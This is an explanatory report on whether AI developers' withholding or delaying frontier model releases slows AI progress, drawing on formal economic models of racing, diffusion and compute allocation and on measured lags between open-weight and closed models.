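# Whether holding back frontier AI releases slows AI progress

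## What release restraint is, and what it would mean for it to slow the field

Release restraint is an AI developer's choice to withhold, delay or limit access to a model it has already trained. The choice matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. One form of restraint is a release hold, in which a finished model stays out of general release for a time because its developer decided so or a government asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a hold in which the company gave the model only to a small group of security partners. Safety is the usual stated reason for a hold, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may also hesitate to sell a model that would speed up its competitors' research.

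Holding back a model can keep a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it. Whether it also slows AI progress across the field depends on what the developer and its rivals do in the meantime.

Holding back a release also differs from a training pause, which stops or delays training itself and so leaves the developer without a better model to use. A developer that only holds back a release can keep using and improving the new model. A company can also do both at once. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI delaying Astra's release and promising to slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that by November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train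 them at all.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing a frontier model. The developer first collects and cleans data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from large amounts of text, images or audio. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Developers usually alternate between refining and testing the model until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they combine the model with filters, web access and other software, deploy the resulting system, and keep updating it.

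A developer normally starts with internal deployment, using the model for its own work, including research on the next model. Delaney and colleagues recount that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. GPT-5 is known to have had three weeks of testing by an outside group, though OpenAI may have used it internally for longer.

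A developer can hold back at several points along this path. It can decline to start a training run, or slow one down. It can finish training and temporarily withhold the model even from its own staff, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review. It can use the model in-house and give no outsider access. Nothing obliges it to go further, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models stay inside the company for their whole lifetime. It can give selected partners access. Or it can release the model with limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access as ways to do this. With hosted access, customers use the model on someone else's servers and cannot download it.

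Only a decision about the training run itself is a training pause. Every later choice leaves the developer with a trained model. Bengio and colleagues find that recent capability gains have come increasingly from work done after pretraining, so a developer can keep improving a model while withholding it.

### Four outcomes that people run together

When someone claims that a hold "slowed AI", they could have any of four things in mind.

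The technical frontier is the capability of the best model that exists anywhere, released or not. The public frontier is the capability of the best model that the general public can use. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model, still months from release, that could reach gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between one company's best internal model and its best public one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, makes this gap its main objection to holding back releases, arguing that a delay only widens it unless the company also slows development and internal deployment.

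A hold can also affect who leads, which could mean the company with the best model in its data centre or the one with the best model on sale, and these may be different companies. It can also affect the lag, the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. A hold can change any one of these four without changing the others.

### Two labs and one hold

Suppose two AI companies, Lab A and Lab B, are working towards the same level of capability. Lab A has a model at that level ready in January but decides to withhold it until July. Lab B will reach the same level in April, whatever Lab A does, and will release its model immediately.

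The hold delays the public's access to a model of this level from January to April, when B releases one, so the public frontier slips by three months. The technical frontier doesn't move, because A's model existed in January either way, and B is still three months behind. The hold does change the market, since B sells the best available model from April, and by the time A releases in July, customers have been able to buy a model of the same level for three months. An outsider who knew only the release dates would conclude that A was three months behind B, when it was actually three months ahead.

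The length of the hold matters less than one might expect. Had A released in March, after two months, the public would have waited two months and A would still have come first. Had A held its model for two years, the public would have waited three months, exactly as with the July date. So the public delay is the shorter of the hold and the rival's lag. If *h* is the hold and *l* the lag, both in months, then

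public delay = min(*h*, *l*).

After the third month, A loses sales by holding back but causes no further delay. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes a similar limit for a developer that slows its own development and uses its lead for safety work: "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you".

Three months is a realistic figure for the example. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, reports that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Even if open-weight models were the only competition, no single company could keep a given level of capability from the public for much more than four months by holding back a release.

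The rule assumes that B releases as soon as it can. If B instead holds its model for two months, the public waits until June. The public gets the capability as soon as any lab that has reached it chooses to release it, so a single lab that is close behind and unwilling to wait limits how long the others can delay access. Restraint by several labs together can therefore delay access much more than the same restraint by one.

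It also assumes that B's progress doesn't depend on A's, and the argument relies more on this assumption. If B could reach the level in April only by studying A's model from January, and would otherwise need until June, then the hold delays B by two months. The public waits five months, and B's lag behind A grows from three months to five.

| | A releases in January | A holds until July, B independent | A holds until July, B loses two months |
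|---|---|---|---|
| Capability first exists | January | January | January |
| Public can first use it | January | April | June |
| First on the market | A | B | B |
| B's lag behind A | 3 months | 3 months | 5 months |

The rule still holds, but it should use the lag B would have without A's release. In the extreme case, B cannot build a comparable model until it has seen A's, so the public waits the full six months and A remains the market leader.

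The top row of the table never changes, because a hold cannot undo a model that already exists. It can affect the technical frontier only at the next step. Suppose A will reach the next level in October, and B would reach it in September if it could learn from A's January release, or in November if it couldn't. The hold then delays that level by one month, from September to October, because A now gets there first. If B would have taken until December even with the release, slowing it would make no difference to the technical frontier. A hold can therefore slow the technical frontier only by slowing a rival that would otherwise have set the next record, or by slowing A's own next model.

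### How a release could change the pace

A release could affect how fast the field advances by five routes.

- Rivals can learn from the released model, either by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation, or by working out the methods behind it.
- Rivals can use the model as a tool in their own research, for example to write code and run experiments.
- Sales bring in revenue and attract investment, which pay for more chips and more staff.
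- A strong release puts competitors under pressure to answer it, by releasing sooner or by putting more into training.
- Serving customers takes up chips that the developer could otherwise use for research.

Diffusion is the spread of methods and capability from the leader to its rivals, by any means. A hold blocks only part of it. News that something is possible can be enough for others to work out how to do it, even without access to the model. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a 2024 post about an earlier Anthropic model, gives an example. After OpenAI announced that its GPT models could insert text into the middle of a passage, an outside researcher soon guessed at a way of rearranging the training data that would produce the ability. The post also points out that employees change jobs and talk at parties, and they can do both while a model is unreleased.

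Such hints could be very useful. Epoch AI estimates that only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. If much of the rest went to finding out what works, a follower who already knew could skip part of the search.

Competitive pressure is harder to assign to one part of the example. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on key benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products to respond. Such a response might produce better models sooner. It might also only lead a company to release a model it already had, with less testing, which would advance the public frontier but not the technical one.

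The chips route works in the opposite direction from the other four. A company that withholds its best model may have chips to spare for building the next one, so a hold could speed up the technical frontier. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that deployment and development trade off directly while computing power is scarce. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of it to research and development. How many chips a hold would free is unclear, since customers may keep using the company's older models.

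Some proposals for slowing AI development rely on this trade-off. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the government could require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing, such as 70 percent, on outside customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how companies could disclose such a split and how auditors could check it. In their illustration, research that advances capabilities falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent, while serving customers takes 51 percent. Under such a scheme, a company slows its development while selling as much as it can, which is close to the opposite of holding back a release.

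Some of these routes would slow the field and others would speed it up, so logic alone cannot settle which effect is larger. *Beware delaying public deployment*, for example, opposes most holds but concedes that faster research by rivals is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model.

### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of a hold would require comparing the same year with and without it, which is impossible. Comparing periods with holds to periods without them is a poor substitute, because developers do not choose at random which models to withhold. Anthropic, for example, cited Mythos Preview's large increase in capabilities as the reason for holding it back. If companies tend to hold back the models that represent the biggest jumps, holds will coincide with rapid progress even if they slow it somewhat.

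Some evidence can still narrow the range. Measurements of how quickly rivals catch up provide an estimate of *l*, but almost all of them come from periods when leaders did release their models, so they may understate how long a rival would need on its own. Records of distillation show that rivals learn from released models, but converting that into months requires further assumptions. Company disclosures about internal use can show whether work on the next model continued during a hold, and financial accounts can show how much of that work depended on sales. Release dates and capability scores would reveal a large slowdown, but they could easily miss a delay of a few weeks because releases are irregular anyway.

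Comparisons between regions come closer to an experiment. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by four companies between June 2018 and May 2026, and examines how often new models reached Europe late and how far regulation was the cause. When a model is available in one region but not another, the first region gives some idea of the access the second would have had without the delay. But this works only for effects on public access. Both regions share the same technical frontier, so there is no comparison group for effects on the frontier itself.

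Researchers can use formal models to estimate how AI would have progressed under a different policy. AI Futures Project, for instance, runs its model of AI progress with and without a proposed policy and compares the results, which are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

The remaining method is to take a single release and ask what rivals could have learned from it that they did not already know. The Claude 3 post does this for OpenAI. Google had already published results for its Gemini Ultra model, so OpenAI could have learned only from what was new in Claude 3. The post therefore estimates that the release led to three months of faster progress at worst, and notes that the people who could check this guess are at OpenAI.

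## What formal models say about one developer holding back

The example of Lab A and Lab B relied on assumptions about how a hold would affect A's next model and B's progress. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a formal model for calculating these effects, and published it in November 2026 in several linked papers on racing between labs, safety research and international agreements.

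None of these papers is about withholding a finished model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for slowing a leading lab. They limit how the lab uses its chips, which of its models its researchers may work with, or how much danger it may create each month. All six let the lab release its models whenever it likes. But withholding a model would change several quantities in Gan's equations, so one can use them to work out its effects.

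### From chips to capability

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, written *F*, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

A lab has a stock of compute, *K*, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. The stock doubles every six months. The lab gives a share *i* of it to customers, *x* to research that makes models more capable, and *s* to safety research, so that

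*i* + *x* + *s* = 1.

At what Gan calls full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Capability then grows according to

growth of *F* per month = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε.

φ(*F*) is research productivity, which rises with capability because better models help to build their successors. Gan assumes it rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε determines how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan sets it at one half, so a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. At full speed, the period takes 18 months, and the lab needs about 15 of them to get halfway.

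In this equation, a lab's productivity depends on the best model it has, whether or not the public can use it. Holding back a release would therefore not affect the lab's progress if its compute and research share stayed the same.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives how long the period lasts for any constant research share. Dividing the growth equation by φ(*F*) leaves only research compute on the right-hand side. Adding up both sides from start to finish then shows that the lab has to get through a fixed total of research work, however fast it goes. The full-speed lab gets through it in 18 months, which tells us how large the total is. A lab with share *x* arrives after *T* months, where

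e^(γ*T*) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^ε × (e^(γ*T*₀) − 1).

In this formula *x*₀ is the full-speed share of 50 percent, *T*₀ is 18 months, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every year. With Gan's numbers it becomes

*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)).

Halving the share of compute used for research to 25 percent raises the time to 22.1 months. That is only about four months longer, partly because of the square root and partly because the lab keeps adding chips, so it has more of them when it reaches the later stages.

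Research productivity cancels out of the formula, so the result doesn't depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, as long as the stretch of progress takes 18 months at full speed. The formula can therefore be used for ordinary progress as well as a takeoff.

### A hold that frees chips for research

Gan does not apply the formula to withheld releases, so the following is this report's own calculation. Suppose a lab withholds its new model, serves fewer customers as a result, and gives the spare chips to its researchers. In this model, the hold speeds the lab up. If the research share rises from 50 to 60 percent, the lab arrives after 17.0 months instead of 18. If it stops serving customers altogether and keeps only its 5 percent for safety, the research share is 95 percent and it arrives after 14.6 months.

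Those figures apply only if the lab gives its customers less computing power for the whole period, and holds are usually much shorter. For a six-month hold, one can add up the research work month by month, using the higher research share of computing power during the hold and the usual share afterwards. The same method works for a six-month training pause, when capability research stops but new chips keep arriving.

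| What the lab does for six months | Arrival, if it starts in month 0 | Arrival, if it starts in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| Withholds a release, research share 60% | 17.8 months | 17.6 months |
| Withholds a release, research share 95% | 17.0 months | 16.5 months |
| Pauses training | 20.4 months | 22.4 months |

With the 60 percent share, the lab gains one to two weeks. The pause sets it back by two and a half to four and a half months, less than the six months the pause lasts, again because the lab returns to a larger stock of chips. Similarly, according to Gan, a lab that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path exactly, a year behind, with one eighth of its compute instead of one half.

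Holds and pauses have opposite effects. The effect of the hold is small, but several of the inputs used to estimate it are assumptions.

The exponent of one half is one of them. The hold also speeds up the lab if the exponent is one quarter or one, but by different amounts. A permanent rise to 60 percent would bring arrival to 17.4 months with an exponent of one quarter and to 16.6 months with an exponent of one. For the 95 percent share, the range is wider, from 15.9 months down to 13.4.

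The time saved depends more on how the lab splits its compute to begin with. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that serving paying customers took up at most 27 percent of one leading developer's compute spending in its 2026 accounts. A lab that gave 27 percent to customers, 5 percent to safety and 68 percent to research would have less compute to move, so taking every chip away from customers would save it 1.8 months, compared with 3.4 in the baseline. If customers stay on older models, holding back a release may free few or no chips.

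It is also unclear how easily developers can switch chips from one use to another. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but reports the company's warning that it could end up with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

The assumption that most favours the speed-up is that compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab earns. If lost sales left the lab with one sixth fewer chips, 60 percent of the smaller stock would equal 50 percent of the larger one, and the gain would disappear. With a larger loss, holding back would slow the lab down. Whether that could happen depends on how much of the lab's chip spending is funded by sales, which the model leaves out.

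### What a follower loses

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country that is behind. Its capability, *F*_B, grows by two routes:

growth of *F*_B per month = own research + δ × (*F* − *F*_B).

The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fraction δ of its gap with the leader, so it learns quickly when far behind and slowly when close. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

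Gan infers δ from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan takes six months for the lead and twelve for the catch-up time, then solves for the mix of research and diffusion that would produce both. In the resulting model, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of its initial progress. The follower's own research is about as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

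A version with constant speeds shows why a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a halted leader. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, catch-up time is

*T** = ln(1 + *u*)/δ.

Suppose the follower was keeping pace with the leader, and diffusion made up 80 percent of its progress. Then *u* is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or 13.3 percent a month, so the follower takes 12.1 months to catch up. It starts at its old speed but slows as there is less left to learn from the leader, and it covers the last part of the distance mostly through its own research.

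During a hold the leader does not halt. It goes on training while giving the follower less to learn from, which in the equation means a lower δ. Gan calculates the effect of halving δ only for a leader that has halted, and finds that catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. For a leader that keeps moving at a constant speed ν, against a follower whose own research runs at speed *a*, Gan shows that the gap settles at

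(ν − *a*)/δ.

Halving δ doubles this gap, so a leader that permanently cut diffusion in half would end up twelve months ahead instead of six. The follower would slow down at first, but as the gap widened it would have more to learn, and its speed would recover until it matched the leader's again. Secrecy of this kind therefore lengthens the lag without lowering the follower's long-run rate of progress.

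A temporary hold has a smaller effect. In the constant-speed version, if the lab's hold halves diffusion for six months, the lag grows from 6 months to 8.0 by the end of the hold. Once the lab releases the model and diffusion returns to normal, the extra lag halves about every five months.

Another way to model the hold is to assume that the follower learns only from released models. It can then keep learning from the last release but not from the leader's newer work, so it progresses as it would if the leader had halted. After six months the lag is 7.9 months, almost the same as before. In the extreme case, a hold that stopped all diffusion, including from older models, would bring the lag to 10.8 months.

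All of this depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. Gan also calculates catch-up times for followers that have more compute and rely less on diffusion. The table lists these times alongside the extra lag that a six-month hold would cause, assuming constant speeds.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader | Extra lag if the hold halves diffusion | Extra lag if the hold stops diffusion |
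|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 2.0 months | 4.9 months |
| 61% | 9.1 | 1.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 41% | 7.6 | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 0% | 6.0 | none | none |

The top row describes a country with far less compute than the leader. Two American labs with similar numbers of chips could be much nearer the bottom, where holding back a release has little effect on the rival. Even for the original follower, the 81 percent diffusion share is uncertain because it depends on the length of the lead. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lead implies a share of 94 percent, and an eight-month lead implies only 58 percent.

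The technical frontier does not move in any of these cases, because the leader's progress in this model does not depend on the follower. Real leaders sometimes learn from the labs behind them, and a follower close enough to overtake the leader could set the next record. With Gan's baseline numbers, the follower is far from overtaking.

A hold and slower development restrain a rival in different ways. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. In the equation, this reduces *F* itself. A hold limits distillation, but the better algorithms still exist and can still be stolen.

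### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In Gan's model of racing, rivals react when one developer holds back, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that they carry on unchanged. Three equal labs each choose a research share for the whole takeoff period. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Going faster also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three, but each lab counts only its own share of the risk it adds.

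In Gan's model, labs acting independently put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, each puts in 0.06 percent and they finish in 69 months. The 69 months is a result of the model, but the 18 months is an input, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would pick a 50 percent share.

Gan then holds one lab to a low share and lets the other two respond. The paper reports the effect on risk: when one lab drops to 0.06 percent, it achieves 27 percent of the reduction in catastrophe probability that the common rule would. The fastest lab's arrival date, which can be calculated from the arrival formula, is a better measure of the field's pace.

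| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | First lab arrives | Arrival if all three adopt the restrained share | Share of the common rule's risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 69 months | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 33 months | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 28 months | 30% |

In this model, one lab that almost stops its research delays the frontier by about two months, compared with 51 months under the common rule. That lab achieves 4 percent of the common rule's delay but 27 percent of its risk reduction. The shares differ because each lab produces a third of the risk, and a lab that almost stops removes most of its own third whatever the others do, while the date of the first arrival depends on the labs that are still racing.

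This is restraint in research, which goes much further than withholding a model. A lab that only withholds a model keeps its research share at 50 percent or raises it.

The rivals in the table slow down because the restrained lab has largely dropped out of the contest, so they gain less by hurrying. Whether rivals slow down depends on the value of the prize. If one of three labs makes a small change, the others slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab's business is worth without it, and speed up when it is worth less than that. Gan's baseline sets the ratio at exactly three, so the others don't react to a small change.

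The common rule's delay is sensitive to other inputs. The baseline assumes a 75 percent chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in catastrophe. If that chance is 25 percent, Gan finds that the common rule would allow 0.72 percent research, which by the arrival formula means the labs finish after about 48 months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, they would finish after 30 months. The gap between one lab holding back and all three doing so narrows in these cases, but a single lab still can't do much to change when its rivals arrive.

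Gan's racing model covers how labs respond to each other but leaves out learning between them, while the follower model includes a rival's learning and assumes its plans stay fixed. Analyzing a held-back release that both slowed a rival's learning and changed its incentives would require combining the two models.

### Secrecy as a reason to race

Gan also considers the opposite of withholding, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the reason to race would disappear, and in the model labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan adds that if publication is delayed, the publishing lab has a head start for that long, and some of the reason to race returns.

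Gan's model does not show that ordinary releases slow the field, because selling access to an AI system is very different from publishing the methods behind it. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read what the labs published too. Only a narrower point about hidden leads carries over.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse that point directly. In their model, two firms can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. Neither firm can see the other's new capability until it is deployed, *L* months after it comes into being. If both are moving at the pace of safety and one secretly switches to full speed, its hidden lead by the time the other notices is

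*L* × (1 − *g*).

If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, a secret sprint gains a lead equal to three months of development at full speed. A longer lag makes the sprint more tempting. When the danger is very low, the firms race regardless of the lag. When it is moderate, they can keep to the slower pace only if the lag is short enough. When it is high enough, they can keep to that pace however long the lag is.

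If labs routinely held models back for a long time, uncertainty about what the others had, rather than the lack of public access, could make them work faster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators. A lab could do that while still withholding the model.

### Who a hold delays

The earlier rule set the public delay equal to the hold or the rival's lag, whichever is shorter, and treated the lag as a single known number. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) treats the lag as uncertain and lets it vary between groups. Commey argues that withholding a model that both attackers and defenders could use delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability.

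A group might build a substitute, steal one, distill one from a hosted model, or wait for another company's release. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance per month of succeeding, its rate, written λ. The group gets the capability as soon as any one route succeeds. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …, and the expected wait is 1/λ.

A well-resourced rival lab might have three routes to a withheld capability. Its own research would take 12 months on average, another company's comparable release 6 months, and a leak 24 months. The monthly rates are 1/12, 1/6 and 1/24, which add up to 7/24, so the expected wait is 24/7, or about 3.4 months. That is shorter than the average wait for the fastest single route because any of the three could come through early. A small lab might have only one route, with an average wait of 24 months.

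If the developer withholds its model for *h* months, a group waits until the hold ends or until it finds a substitute, whichever happens first. The average delay is

(1 − e^(−λ*h*))/λ.

In the model, a six-month hold delays the rival lab by 2.8 months on average and the small lab by 5.3. Extending the hold to two years adds only 0.6 months to the rival's delay, but almost ten months to the small lab's. As a hold gets longer, more of the delay falls on groups with few alternatives. These groups usually wouldn't have set the next record, so a long hold slows the technical frontier less than its length suggests.

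Commey's paper compares sophisticated attackers with ordinary defenders, whereas this report applies its formula to competing developers. The paper's illustrative rates imply that attackers take an average of 1.05 years to gain a capability by another route, and defenders 1.43 years. At those rates, a six-month hold delays attackers by 4.8 months and defenders by 5.1, so both groups wait for most of the hold and differ by only 0.3 months. The claim that withholding delays "only" those without other routes is therefore accurate only when those routes are fast compared with the hold, because slow routes leave everyone waiting.

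Which group gains more from a release can also change. In an example from Commey, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do, and an immediate release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability after one year as to the defenders'.

The assumption that the routes are independent is the one most likely to fail when the groups are rival developers. In the example, the other company's release might itself have drawn on the withheld model, and without it might take 12 months on average instead of 6. The rival lab's expected wait would then rise from 3.4 months to 4.8, and the average delay from a six-month hold would rise from 2.8 months to 3.4. A constant monthly chance of success also describes research poorly, since research rarely succeeds in its first week. If the rival always needed exactly 3.4 months, a six-month hold would delay it by the full 3.4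 months instead of 2.8.

Commey chose the rates for illustration rather than estimating them. The paper's review of the evidence ends with a list of six quantities that the model requires but that remain unmeasured. The first is how long a sophisticated actor needs to obtain an adequate substitute through any channel.

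## How fast rivals catch up

Several groups have measured how long rivals take to match a released model. This is the closest available guide to how long they would take to match a withheld one. These lags limit how long one company can keep a capability from the public, though they vary a good deal depending on the test.

### How to measure a lag

The simplest method uses a single score for overall capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a developer published an open-weight model's parameters to the first day the public could use a proprietary model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached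 that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

By 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, because no better one had been released for 29 days. A lag is shortest on the day a follower releases a model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Lags measured on release day are therefore lower than averages over several months.

The alternative is to time followers on individual benchmarks. Researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measure the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, crossed several of them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months, for each. R1 is also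 130 days behind in Raschka's index comparison.

Measuring the lag by when models cross a threshold requires fairly complete data. If nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed first, the measured lag will be too long, because it will end with a later model that someone did test.

The 4.3-month figure is the lag as of January 2025, when the gap closed. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model would rather know how long rivals will take to catch up from today, but nobody can observe that until they do. The data exclude thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed yet, because those lags are still running. If followers are falling further behind, the latest figures will underestimate future lags.

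### Open-weight models and the closed frontier

Epoch AI compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap in score was about 7 points.

The four-month lag for 2026 comes from a second Epoch AI study, which covered January to May and found an 8-point gap in scores. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so a four-month lag looks surprisingly short.

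Part of the explanation is Epoch's rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch refits the index many times on resampled benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits, so it can count as level with a model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

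Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 from March and GPT-5.5's 162 from April.

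The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own hacking tests. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Measured lags are longest on private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret. In a spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, which used the threshold method and about 110 crossings, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has since grown on both kinds of test.

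That comparison involved a fair amount of judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which crossings to count, and the researchers then overruled some of its decisions, always to include more crossings.

### Why the figures differ

A single model's measured lag can double depending on the test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that it matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on a general index. On AISI's cyber tasks that each test a specific skill, it matched the best models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a corporate network, a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

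Differences in training probably explain much of the gap between private and public tests. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively towards well-known public benchmarks, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI says such tuning may make its own four-month estimate too low. That estimate fits the range for public tests, as expected, since Epoch AI's index relies on public benchmark results.

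The private figures could also be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, may have raised the scores of closed models. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck.

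Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a seven-month lag on a visual test that Epoch built itself, which involves reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The lag may be longer in everyday work than on any benchmark, because the large closed developers have more business customers to learn from, but this is speculation.

Timing explains some of the disagreement about the lag in cybersecurity. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, eight weeks before Epoch published its estimate of a six- to seven-month lag, so at least eight weeks of that lag built up after the model came out. At release, GLM-5.3 was at most four months behind GPT-5.5 and five and a half behind GPT-5.4, which is close to AISI's result.

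Comparisons across years are less reliable. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. On an index built from today's hardest tests, models from 2023 all score near the bottom and their order is mostly noise. The rise from three months to four in Epoch's studies is small and may not mean much, particularly because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one covers only five months.

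A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability if the leaders have just made a big jump. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index, level with a model from March, while the best closed model already had 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still well below the best closed American models.

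### American and Chinese rivals

The gaps between the leading American developers are much smaller than the gap between any of them and open-weight models. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis show how long each company took to reach two levels on the ECI.

| Level on the ECI | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153.4 | 18 November 2025 | 23 days later | 79 days later |
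| 156.0 | 19 February 2026 | 14 days later | 56 days later |

These lags are rough because the models' error ranges overlap and a small change in the threshold can affect them. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed the 156.0 threshold by only 0.2 points and would have missed a threshold of 156.6, the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October with a score of 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out six weeks earlier. At that point, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, according to Epoch AI. It still led Raschka's index on 3 December, so no rival had matched it for at least three weeks.

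Chinese developers have historically been further behind. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

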